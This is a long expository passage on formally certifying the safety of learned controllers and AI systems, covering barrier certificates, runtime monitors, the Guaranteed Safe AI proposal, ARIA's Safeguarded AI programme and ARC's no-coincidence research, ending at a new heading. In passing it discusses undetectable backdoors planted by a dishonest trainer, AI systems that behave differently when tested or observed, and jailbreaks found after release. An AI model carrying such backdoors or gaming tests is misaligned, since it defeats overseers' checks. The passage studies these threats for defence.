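The region of attraction is the set of states from which the system settles at the target. A Lyapunov function V gives an estimate of this region. If V and the world model are continuous, any bounded set V(x) ≤ c that fits inside the region where the Lyapunov conditions hold is part of the region of attraction.

### The learner and the verifier

Finding a certificate for the simplified patient takes no search. When the dynamics are nonlinear and the controller is a network, writing one by hand may be hopeless, so researchers train a second network to serve as V or B. Training usually enforces the conditions only at sampled states, as *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) explains, so a verifier then has to check the whole continuous region.

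*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes methods that combine learning and verification in a loop called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. The learner proposes a certificate, and the verifier looks for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If the verifier finds one, the learner uses that state to correct the certificate and tries again.

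Suppose a learner seeks a barrier certificate of the form |x| − c and starts with c = 0.6. The verifier returns the state 0.6 with the action 0.4, which leads to 0.7. If the learner raises c just enough to include the new state, the verifier returns a step from 0.7 to 0.75, then one from 0.75 to 0.775, and so on. The value of c approaches 0.8 without reaching it, so the loop never ends. A learner that jumped to 0.85 would succeed at once, since 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.4 is 0.825, which is below 0.85.

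The quality of the learner affects whether the loop finishes, but nobody has to trust the learner, or the counterexamples, which are easy to confirm. Only the verifier's last check, which reports that no counterexample exists, needs trust.

How much the checker must be trusted depends on the certificate. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann gives Lyapunov functions as the standard example of a certificate that is much easier to check than to find, so that AI can do the searching while the checker stays small. This is clearly right for a simple Lyapunov function such as x². When the function is a neural network, however, checking it means searching a continuous region for violations, and *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge in training such functions. The final checker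 is then a large solver or network verifier. A regulator who distrusts it would want it to write out a proof, as Marabou does for claims about a network's outputs.

### Small systems and an unverified centre

Typical successes involve systems with few dimensions. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), a learned controller holds an iron ball at a chosen height, and three numbers describe the system's state. The solver dReal, which handles nonlinear constraints on real numbers, confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout a specified region. A numerical calculation suggested that the controller also works from some starting states that the certificate doesn't cover.

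The researchers needed a separate argument for the ball immediately around the target. V must decrease everywhere except at the target, but the decrease shrinks towards zero as the system approaches it, and a solver with finite accuracy eventually cannot distinguish a tiny decrease from none. The researchers therefore calculated how small disturbances behave near the target and found that these die out.

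Others leave a small area around the target unverified. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) excludes a set of the form V(x) ≤ c, which improves on the earlier practice of excluding a rectangle. Because V decreases at the edge of this set, a system that enters it cannot leave. For a patient, glucose would end up within a narrow band around the target, which is probably good enough.

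The number of dimensions is a more serious limit. Dividing each dimension into 100 intervals gives a million boxes for a three-dimensional state and 10²⁴ for a twelve-dimensional one. Verifiers avoid dividing the whole space this finely, but they need small boxes wherever their bounds are loose. *Two-Stage Learning* uses α,β-CROWN, one of the strongest network verifiers, in place of dReal, and reports that verification is still hard to scale to higher dimensions for this reason.

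Tighter bounds allow larger boxes. Suppose a condition has the form Φ(x) ≥ 0, and the verifier evaluates Φ at the centre c of a box. If g is the steepness of Φ at c and H limits how fast that steepness can change, then at any distance r from the centre

Φ(x) ≥ Φ(c) − g · r − ½H · r²

If Φ(c) is 0.3, g is 1 and H is 4, every point within 0.2 of the centre satisfies the condition, because the right-hand side is still 0.02 at that distance. With H = 40, the same calculation covers a distance of only about 0.1. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions* derives bounds of this type for networks whose outputs cannot change too fast.

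### A valid proof about the wrong patient

Suppose now that the simplified patient's body corrects deviations more slowly than the engineers believed. After each step 70 per cent of the difference remains, so the true coefficient is 0.7 and not 0.5. The controller keeps to its limit but makes the largest permitted adjustment upwards every time, u = 0.4. Starting from 0.5, the state becomes

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.75

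0.7 × 0.75 + 0.4 = 0.925

0.7 × 0.925 + 0.4 = 1.0475

After three steps the patient is in danger, even though the barrier certificate was valid and every checker worked correctly. The proof showed that a patient with a coefficient of 0.5 stays safe, but this patient's coefficient is different.

The mathematical remedy is to prove the claim for a range of patients. For example, if the coefficient can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7 and the pump's effect is at most 0.27, then |x| ≤ 0.9 is invariant, because 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.9. This protects the slower patient but reduces the pump's maximum effect by about a third. If the engineers knew only that the coefficient was between 0 and 1, a certificate that ignores how the controller chooses its actions would allow no adjustment. To prove anything, they would have to analyse the controller itself, which is harder. Someone must also study patients to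 justify the range.

### Checking a certificate before each action

All these certificates are produced before the system goes into use. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, describes a self-driving car that produces a new certificate for each action while it is driving. A small program called a monitor checks the certificate before the action reaches the brakes or the steering.

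Monitors are an old idea. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a simpler one, based on the 747, that keeps the aircraft within the older design's limits. In a car, the difficulty is usually perception, because interpreting the sensor data takes large, unverified networks. A monitor that uses these networks depends on their being correct, and one that interprets the data by simpler means will make mistakes. In snow, for example, a LiDAR laser scanner records reflections from snowflakes. A monitor that brakes for a few nearby reflections will stop the car for no reason, and one that waits for many may let it hit a motorcycle.

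Certified control leaves the main controller to interpret the sensor data but requires it to supply evidence that its proposed action is safe. To continue straight ahead, the controller submits a selection of LiDAR points. Each point shows that nothing blocked the line between the scanner and the place where the light was reflected. The monitor checks that the points lie beyond the stopping distance, cover the lane ahead, and have no gaps wide enough to hide an obstacle of a given size. The controller can leave out reflections from snowflakes, and the monitor doesn't need to check how it recognised them. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the controller cannot invent readings.

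Chow and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, the controller filtered out the confetti and the monitor accepted the remaining points. They then altered the controller so that it also mistook thin obstacles for snow, and tested it with plastic cables representing fallen branches. Filtering out the cables left gaps in the points, so the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code and the controller had 2,231.

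They also had the controller submit the position of the lane lines with the camera image. This certificate gives weaker evidence, because a painted line is a convention and not a physical obstacle. The monitor checked that the lines were parallel, were the right distance apart and matched bright marks in the image. On recordings from real drives it caught several errors by the lane-detection software, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or other cars hid them. Sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line, and has apparently led some Teslas to steer towards the barrier. The team added LiDAR points to the certificate for such cases, to show that the line lay on the ground. The controller calculated where the ground was but gave no evidence for it, so that calculation was still in the trusted base.

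The monitor does not need a prediction of where obstacles will be, which removes one large part of the world model. The model must still cover the stopping distance, the reliability of the sensors and brakes, and the size of obstacle that matters. With the settings Chow and colleagues describe for a car at 70 miles per hour, an accepted certificate rules out another car in the lane ahead but not a motorcycle. A smaller permitted gap would rule out the motorcycle but would require a larger certificate. The monitor also can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same shape.

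### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, generalise this kind of argument to AI systems of any ability. The seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers. On their definition, a guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

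- The world model describes how the AI system affects its environment.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the simplified pump, these are the equation for x′, the requirement that |x| stays below 1, and the check of the barrier certificate. The guarantee can be a proof that nothing bad ever happens, a proven upper limit on the probability of harm, or, where no proof is available, an estimate of such a limit that becomes reliable with more computation. After a finite amount of computation, such an estimate can't be checked the way a proof can, so the weakest version of the proposal loses part of what makes certificates useful.

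The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, if possible by overestimating what could happen. The pump with the wrong coefficient would therefore not count as guaranteed safe. But no verifier can confirm that this requirement is met, since it is about how the model relates to real patients. Meeting it remains a task for science and engineering.

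They support this approach mainly by arguing against relying on tests. People tested the model behind ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a system, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger, and cryptographers have shown how to make backdoors that testers have practically no chance of finding. Relying on tests also means assuming that the system will meet similar conditions in use. That assumption fails if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, or if an AI system can recognise a test and behave differently in it.

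The amount of testing required is also a problem. Chow and colleagues cite an estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95 per cent confidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo, with one of the best records, had driven 20 million at the time.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. This is good evidence that theory can make engineering safer, but weaker evidence for their proposal. Engineers could test their theory of loads and materials piece by piece in experiments, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system's advice affects the people who follow it.

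### Proofs from untrusted AI systems

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the seventeen authors, had made the case more confidently in 2023. They want people to treat powerful AI systems as adversaries, whether acting for themselves or for malicious humans. They argue that even the most capable adversary cannot prove a falsehood or break the laws of physics, and that protection against it can therefore rest only on proofs and physical laws.

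Under their proposal, anyone can write the proof, including an untrusted AI system, but people must control the program that checks it. Omohundro's example is Metamath, a system for formal mathematics with so few rules that one checker for it is a Python program of about 350 lines, which verifies some 40,000 theorems in a few seconds. Dangerous equipment, such as DNA synthesisers, would operate only with a proof that the action complies with the rules.

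The Metamath checker is a better candidate than Lean because it is small, and Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. But the claim that an adversary can't prove a falsehood applies only to the logic. An adversary could still attack the checker, the machine it runs on or the rules.

Training poses a further difficulty, because a developer has to run a new network many times before anyone has proved it safe. A network already capable of doing harm could do some during training. A rule that hardware may run only proven software would forbid such training. The developer would instead have to prove that nothing dangerous can get out of the training run, and people who test new networks for faults would have to work within the same restrictions.

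### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started. The original plan, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), was for people and advanced AI systems to build a "gatekeeper" together, a specialised AI that would work out the consequences of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits. ARIA chose nine teams to prepare practical applications. One team, described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), works on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. Network operators had not adopted the learning methods it studies because those methods lacked safety guarantees.

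The programme has since changed course twice. In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the competition for £18 million it had set aside for a new organisation that would develop AI models able to use the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary commercial models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applications to cybersecurity, although the first-round teams could finish their work. Dalrymple became an adviser and Nora Ammann took over as director.

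ARIA also gives the speed of AI progress as the reason for the second change. The programme was meant to show that people could get the benefits of powerful AI through a guarded system instead of open access. By 2026 companies had made powerful models widely available, and Ammann judged that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. Dalrymple had become gloomier about the wider aim. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, he told The Guardian in January 2026 that the science needed to make advanced AI systems reliable would probably not arrive in time, and that the next best thing was to control and limit the harm.

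ARIA now funds an open-source toolkit that lets many AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together, and applications that test what such methods can do. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA funds eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. By December 2026 it was also taking proposals continuously for a scheme in which teams build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each finished system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

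AI could make a difference here because writing proofs by hand takes so much work. The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its correctness proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. The proof was worth the effort. In an American military research programme, verified components including seL4 withstood long attacks by professional testers, even on board a crewed helicopter. If AI agents can produce such proofs in weeks, verified software could become common.

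Software is also the easier case for the world model. A proof about a program relies on a description of the programming language and the processor, which people designed to follow exact rules, unlike a patient's body or the habits of electricity customers. ARIA does not give this as a reason for the change. Ammann still lists power grids and medical devices among the later targets, but success in cybersecurity would provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a patient well enough.

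### Who writes the specification

Critics of Tegmark and Omohundro focused on the difficulty of specifying the properties to be proved. One early example was that an AI system should refuse to help terrorists spread harmful viruses. To prove this, someone would have to define "help", "terrorist" and "virus" as mathematical conditions on the system's inputs and outputs. One critic proposed the much easier task of defining which images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels contain a dog. The best available definition is a network trained to recognise dogs. Nobody has verified that network, so a proof that another system agrees with it would not show that the system recognises dogs correctly.

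An AI system could write the specifications, as some supporters have suggested, but people would then have to trust that system. Suppose the rule is that nobody can fly a certain plane into a building. One system translates the rule into formal conditions, another writes the plane's software and a proof, and a simple checker accepts the proof. If the formal conditions are as long and obscure as a network's weights, nobody can tell whether they express the rule. The checker only verifies that the software meets those conditions, so it would accept a valid proof even if they required the plane to fly into any building its owner chose.

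Omohundro replied that much of safety depends on simple rules. Programs should not read memory that does not belong to them or reveal private data, and robots and cars should not crash into things. For dangerous equipment, he would start by turning existing rules for people, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, into a form a computer can check. In his view, simple limits are enough to prevent the worst outcomes, and finer rules can come later.

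This is a good answer for memory errors, because programmers can define them exactly and the same definition applies to every program. It is less convincing for laboratories, whose rules are written for people who understand their purpose. An AI system that searches for the most effective action that a rule's wording allows may find one that no human would have tried. Harmonic's Aristotle did something similar when it found a trivial proof of a Lean statement that was weaker than Erdős had intended.

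Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm is difficult to define. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over specifications, so that one bad definition does less damage. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over writing proofs. Her programme therefore develops tools to help people review them, for example by showing surprising cases that a specification would allow. It also studies how the people affected should decide which risks are acceptable. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann admits that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system, at scale, remains hard.

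For the simplified pump, a reviewer could read "|x| stays below 1" in a few seconds and ask a doctor whether 1 is the right limit. The proponents' replies are strongest for requirements this short. The proponents have not shown how anyone would review a specification for an AI system that gives medical advice to millions of people.

### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

Andrew Dickson raised the other main objection in 2024. He argued that a proof is about symbols, and guarantees something about the physical world only as far as the symbols describe that world correctly. The most feared AI threats involve systems such as living organisms and human societies, which are far too complex to model with the necessary precision. Even a perfect model would need exact data about the system's present state, which nobody could collect.

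A DNA synthesis machine illustrates his point. Proving that it never makes anything harmful would require a model that predicts what any possible sequence does in a human body. Omohundro's simple rules avoid the need for such a model by limiting the machine to sequences on an approved list, which it can check without predicting their effects. However, the machine could not make most harmless new sequences, including many that researchers want. Its safety would also depend on the judgement of the people who compiled the list.

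Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can be imprecise if it errs on the side of caution. A model that allows for every coefficient between 0 and 0.7 doesn't specify the patient's exact value, but it still supports a proof. This works well for simple physical systems, but a model of a society that included everything that might happen would probably include disasters after every action, and no useful system could then be proved safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that tests rest on assumptions about the world too, often unstated ones, whereas a formal model states its assumptions, so critics can challenge them. That is an advantage over testing, but it doesn't answer Dickson's question.

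Another reply is to keep checking the model after the system is in use. Ammann's programme includes monitors that compare new observations with the world model and raise an alarm when they disagree. For the simplified patient, the model predicts that the largest permitted upward adjustment moves the state from 0.5 to 0.65, but the slower patient reaches 0.75. A monitor with accurate measurements would detect the difference after one step, and a backup controller could then make the largest downward adjustment, bringing the state to 0.7 × 0.75 − 0.4 = 0.125.

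This rescue is possible because the error becomes visible two steps before the danger does, and because the pump has enough power to undo the error. Someone who releases a dangerous organism, or publishes instructions for making one, may have no later chance to correct the mistake.

Finally, the proof has to be about the machine actually in use. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems, since a recipient who took no part in the verification needs a reason to believe the proof is about this system and not another. For software, the recipient can recompute the conditions from the code received, as Necula proposed. But a pump's valves and sensors wear out, and a certificate written at the factory cannot show their state a year later, so someone still has to inspect them.

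## Short explanations of what a trained model does

A regulator can use a certificate only if it is short enough to check. Verifiers that write out proofs have handled networks with one or two thousand ReLUs. A larger pump controller might keep every dose within the limit and yet have no proof short enough to check. But if the network learned a specific method for keeping doses low, explaining that method might lead to a short proof. Researchers have tried this on small models, and some conjecture that any sufficiently surprising property has a short explanation.

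### Some safe networks probably have no short certificate

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network violates a given limit on some input is NP-complete. The claim that no such input exists belongs to coNP, the class of claims whose counterexamples are easy to check. If every true claim of this kind had a short certificate, as every "yes" answer to an NP problem does, then NP would equal coNP, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

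The two questions are connected because a network can encode a logical formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause x ∨ ¬y fails only when x is 0 and y is 1, and ReLU(y − x) is 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. A network that sums one such ReLU per clause outputs the number of clauses its input breaks, so the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when the output is always at least 1. In Philipp's example, every assignment breaks exactly one of the four clauses, so the output is always 1. A full construction needs a few more ReLUs to handle inputs between 0 and 1. Short certificates for all safe networks would therefore give short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas. Haken showed that one method of proof has no short proofs for the pigeonhole formulas. If NP and coNP differ, every proof method lacks short proofs for some unsatisfiable formulas.

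This worst-case result implies that some safe networks lack short certificates, but not that anyone will ever train such a network. A network built to encode a difficult formula has little in common with one trained to dose insulin. The result also doesn't show that trained networks are easy to certify, so researchers have to study trained networks to find out.

### Proving how often a model picks the largest number

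*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether understanding a model makes proofs about it shorter. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a network's weights carry out. The researchers trained 151 very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million.

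They wanted to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy. A proof can establish this limit because the accuracy counts every input equally and depends only on the model's weights, unlike the rate of overdoses among real patients.

Each proof has two parts. The first is a theorem that a certain program, given the weights of any model of this type, returns a number no higher than the model's accuracy. The second is the record of running that program on one model. The theorem is short by comparison, so the length of the proof is roughly the amount of computation in the record.

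The simplest program runs the model on all 17 million inputs and counts the correct answers. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent. This method is the baseline because it requires no understanding of the model, so an explanation is useful only if it leads to a proof that takes less computation. But each additional number in the input multiplies the number of cases by 64, and the researchers had enough computing power to use brute force only for inputs of up to four numbers. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero requires no computation.

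They examined the models' weights and found out how the models do the task. A step called attention gives each of the four numbers a weight and combines their contributions in proportion. This weight grows quickly with the number, so 50 gets about 3.4 times as much as 49. The model then mostly copies whatever received the most weight. Inputs with several numbers just below the largest are difficult. In 49, 49, 49, 50, for example, the 50 gets only slightly more than half the total weight.

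The first shortcut relies on attention taking a weighted average. Take the sequence 10, 50, 20, 30. If the model is right when the 10 and the 20 are both replaced by 10, and when both are replaced by 20, it must also be right on the original. The program therefore checks 10, 50, 10, 30 and 20, 50, 20, 30, along with a few similar sequences. It needs only sequences with at most three different values, which are the largest number, the last number (from whose position the model makes its prediction) and one other. The order of the numbers before the last hardly affects the prediction, so the program assumes the least favourable order instead of trying them all. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3 per cent on average.

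The other 100 of the 102 strategies avoid even checking all combinations of three values. They analyse parts of the model separately and assume the worst about each, which weakens the guarantee because the worst cases may not be able to occur together. For example, the model's lead for the right answer might be the sum of two terms that both depend on the same number y. The first is 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, and the second is about 0 when y = 1 and about 10 when y = 2. The total is always about 10, but adding the smallest value of each term guarantees only about 0.

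Someone who knows that the second term depends almost entirely on y can prove a stronger guarantee. For each y, they move the average of the second term into the first before taking the smallest values, which raises the guarantee to nearly 10. Using this fact about how the actual models work raised their guaranteed accuracy from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of computation, some 2²¹ operations.

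The explanation also has to be accurate. Some of the strategies replace the model's full table of attention scores with a single pattern in which the score depends only on the size of the number. Gross and colleagues found that these strategies gave stronger guarantees for models that followed the pattern more closely. Even in the clearest group, though, how closely a model followed the pattern explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in the guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can use this link to judge an explanation. They turn the explanation into a program that computes a guarantee, then measure how strong the guarantee is and how much computation it takes.

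These proofs are still weak as safety certificates. The models are right on more than 99.9 per cent of inputs, but the best proof that takes less compute than brute force guarantees only 95.3 per cent accuracy. A regulator would not accept that guarantee for a pump that chooses doses.

### Why small errors accumulate

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern approximates the whole product with only a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating each matrix separately, which takes less computation, and assuming that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed practically nothing about accuracy.

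This gets worse as models get deeper. If each layer of a ten-layer network adds an error of 0.01 and at most doubles any error that reaches it, the worst-case error after ten layers is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10. The real error might be a few hundredths, because errors in unrelated directions partly cancel and are seldom magnified as much as possible. A proof can assume that they cancel only if it includes a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason, and suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens.

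People also had to write these proofs by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) proposes a general procedure for turning any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activity in all of a model's layers with one list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Like Murray's certifier for rounding, the proof bounds the error one layer at a time.

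The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The limit was informative for a single layer but too loose to guarantee anything for the whole model. One cause is that several features often act on the same neuron, while the proof treats the strongest as if it acted alone. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the strongest feature's share of the effect on a neuron from 30 to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder still described the model almost as well. Even so, the researchers say the procedure is not yet practical for large models.

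These explanations describe a stand-in for the model, and the stand-in may be wrong. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) give the example of a request about culturing a pathogen that, after a small rewording, most strongly activated features about workplace culture. An auditor who relied on those features would have approved the request. The researchers used network verifiers to prove limits on the difference between the stand-in and the original in single layers of language models such as GPT-2, for all internal states in a region around a given sentence. The limits grew in later layers. Direct attacks also found larger differences there, so the growth was not only due to the verifiers overestimating the difference.

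Retraining one stand-in reduced the proven limit by about 90 per cent. But of the twenty strongest features for a sentence, only two or three provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. This is partly because GPT-2 itself is sensitive to wording, and replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21 per cent of the time. Each guarantee also covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff build each region from the internal states resulting from particular rewordings, and do not prove that it contains every state the earlier layers could produce.

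### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) works with language models of up to three billion weights. A transformer is a series of blocks, and BlockCert copies each one into a simple, explicit format. A file accompanying each copy records how far its outputs differ from the original's on a set of prompts, and includes digital fingerprints of the data. A small program can rerun the comparison and confirm the figures.

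Andric proved in Lean how errors in the copies combine. If the copy of block i differs from the original by at most εᵢ on every possible input, and no later block j magnifies an error by more than Lⱼ, then the outputs of the complete copy and the original model differ by at most

ε₀ · L₁L₂…Lₖ + ε₁ · L₂…Lₖ + … + εₖ

where block k is the last. The theorem holds for any model that meets these conditions, but nobody has shown that a real language model does. For TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, the evidence is as follows.

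| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Errors combine as the formula states | Proved in Lean |
| The copy of block i has an error of at most εᵢ | Measured on ten short prompts, 251 tokens in all |
| Block j magnifies errors by at most Lⱼ | Calculated, with some limits that hold only in a small region |
| The complete copy predicts text as well as the original | Measured on the same ten prompts |

The calculated limits are also very large, ranging from about 160,000 to 600,000 for the five blocks that Andric lists. The measured error of the first block is only 0.002, but if just the other four listed blocks magnified it as much as the limits allow, it would grow to about 6 × 10¹⁸. The largest error Andric observed anywhere in the copied model was about 2.

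The copies also explain less than the word "extraction" suggests, because in these experiments they have the same structure and weights as the original blocks. The remaining differences come only from running the calculation in another program, so it is unsurprising that the two versions predicted text almost equally well. Andric states that the files summarise measurements and guarantee nothing about other prompts. A regulator could still use the files to confirm that the manufacturer reported its tests honestly.

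### The no-coincidence conjecture

The difficulties with these proofs leave open whether a surprising property of a model must have a short explanation of any kind. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of AI safety, think it must. They took the idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who holds that when an outrageous coincidence seems to occur in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if 11 per cent of the digits of π turned out to be threes, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if nobody could prove it.

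The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states this as a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. A circuit takes a string of zeros and ones and passes it through simple gates. It is reversible if every gate can be undone, so that different inputs always give different outputs. A reversible circuit C with 3n-bit inputs and outputs has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros.

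A random circuit almost never has this property. When n is 20, about a trillion inputs (2⁴⁰) end in twenty zeros. If the circuit shuffles strings at random, each of these has about a one-in-a-million chance (2⁻²⁰) of giving an output that ends in twenty zeros. One would expect about a million such outputs, and the chance of getting none is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

which for n = 20 is about 10 to the power of −455,000. Some circuits do have the property. One that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones, but then there is an obvious reason.

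The conjecture says that a fast checker V exists which takes a circuit C and a certificate w and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, there is a certificate of polynomial length that V accepts.
- For 99 per cent of random circuits, V rejects every possible certificate.

V is complete, meaning that it can accept every circuit that has the property, but it need not be sound. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n at random. By the same calculation, it has the property with a probability of about 37 per cent. V may have no way to tell which of these circuits have the property, so the certificate might show only that the first n bits never change. V would then accept all of them, including the roughly 63 per cent that lack the property. This is allowed because such circuits are a tiny fraction of all random circuits. The certificate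 only has to identify a structure that could produce the property.

Requiring V to reject every circuit without property P would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which the researchers, like most others, do not believe. Suppose a circuit tests whether part of its input satisfies a logical formula, leaves the last n bits alone if it does, and flips them if it doesn't. The circuit has P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. A checker that rejected every circuit without P would need a short certificate that the formula is unsatisfiable, but V may accept some of those circuits, so it needs only to recognise that the circuit has this unusual form.

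The property was also chosen deliberately. In an earlier version, the surprising property was that a circuit always outputs 1. That version failed partly because a checker could try a few random inputs without any certificate. Finding a counterexample to property P by trial takes about 2ⁿ attempts, which is impractical for large n.

### The case for the conjecture and the doubts

The main argument is that luck cannot account for property P. The Alignment Research Center suggests random circuits with n² layers of n gates each. For n = 20, there are fewer than 10 to the power of 70,000 such circuits. If each had a chance of 10 to the power of −455,000 of having the property by accident, we would not expect any of them to have it. So if a circuit has the property, some structure is presumably responsible. In a reply to a comment on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the researchers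 add that they generated small circuits with the property, and the reason was obvious in each. This is weak evidence about large circuits, where a structure could be much harder to describe.

Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false, according to the same discussion. One commenter pointed out that some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, and saw no reason why explanations should be different. The researchers replied that an explanation can be a heuristic argument, which makes a claim plausible without proving it. The commenter answered that any fixed system of heuristic arguments would have similar limits. He also thought that many mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than a direct check, such as the fact that a simple program happens to stop after exactly 100 steps.

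The counting argument is a good answer to the example of the program, since some program will stop after 100 steps by chance, but it is a weaker answer to the point about length. It suggests that every circuit with property P has some structure, but the conjecture also requires a short description of that structure that a fast checker can use. No calculation of probabilities shows that such a description exists.

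The Alignment Research Center thinks that the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because they could not rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. A later paper, *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, shows that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger versions. Refuting any of these stronger versions would mean that either the conjecture or the assumption is false.

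### Estimating rare disasters from a model's structure

The researchers have since concentrated on a more practical goal, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls the matching sampling principle. They want an algorithm that uses a model's weights and an explanation of its structure to estimate the model's average behaviour at least as accurately as running the model on random inputs for the same time. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights, and people need not be able to understand it.

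Suppose a disaster happens only when three conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. If the explanation shows that the conditions are independent, the chance of disaster is about 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three rates takes a few million samples, while seeing the disaster would take about 10¹⁸. But if the conditions are not independent, and the same rare inputs trigger all three, the chance could be one in a million.

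The algorithm may not assume that inputs it hasn't tried resemble those it has. If it runs a model on 100 inputs and gets the output 1 each time, and its explanation gives no reason to expect anything but 0 on the other inputs, it must estimate the average over all 2ⁿ inputs as 100/2ⁿ, where an ordinary tester would estimate 1. This rule is meant to guard against a model that behaves well whenever it is likely to be observed.

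Most progress so far has been on networks with random weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of such networks more efficiently than sampling. The organisation has started a public contest to improve on its methods. Explaining a trained network requires explaining what training added. The researcher writes that the team does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this, and that continued failure would be a serious warning sign.

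### Why the trainer has to supply the certificate

Testing cannot replace the certificate. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will reveal. Studying the weights may not help either. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that its code reveals only its output for each input, and the Alignment Research Center accepts that weights disguised this way could defeat its methods.

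The manufacturer is in a better position than the regulator because it knows how it made the network. If it made the network by disguising a simple program, it could hand over that program and the random choices used in the disguise. The regulator could then repeat the process, confirm that the result matches the network, and study the simple program instead. With only the network, the regulator might never be able to reconstruct the program.

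The Alignment Research Center proposes running a second program alongside a network's training to record each structure as it forms. It hopes this program would need no more computation than the training itself. Nobody yet knows how to write such a program for a realistic network.

The regulator would also need a sound checker. The checker in the no-coincidence conjecture rejects 99 per cent of random circuits, but a dishonest manufacturer could deliberately submit a circuit with an innocent-looking structure that the checker accepts and a single hidden harmful input. A sound checker would reject every certificate for that circuit, so it could separate safe networks from harmful ones even when no efficient test can tell them apart.

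## Interactive proofs from an untrusted learner

The certificates in the earlier sections are fixed texts that the manufacturer writes and the regulator reads. In an interactive proof, the regulator also asks random questions, and the manufacturer must answer each one without knowing the next. This lets the regulator check some claims that probably have no certificate short enough to read.

### How random questions expose a false claim

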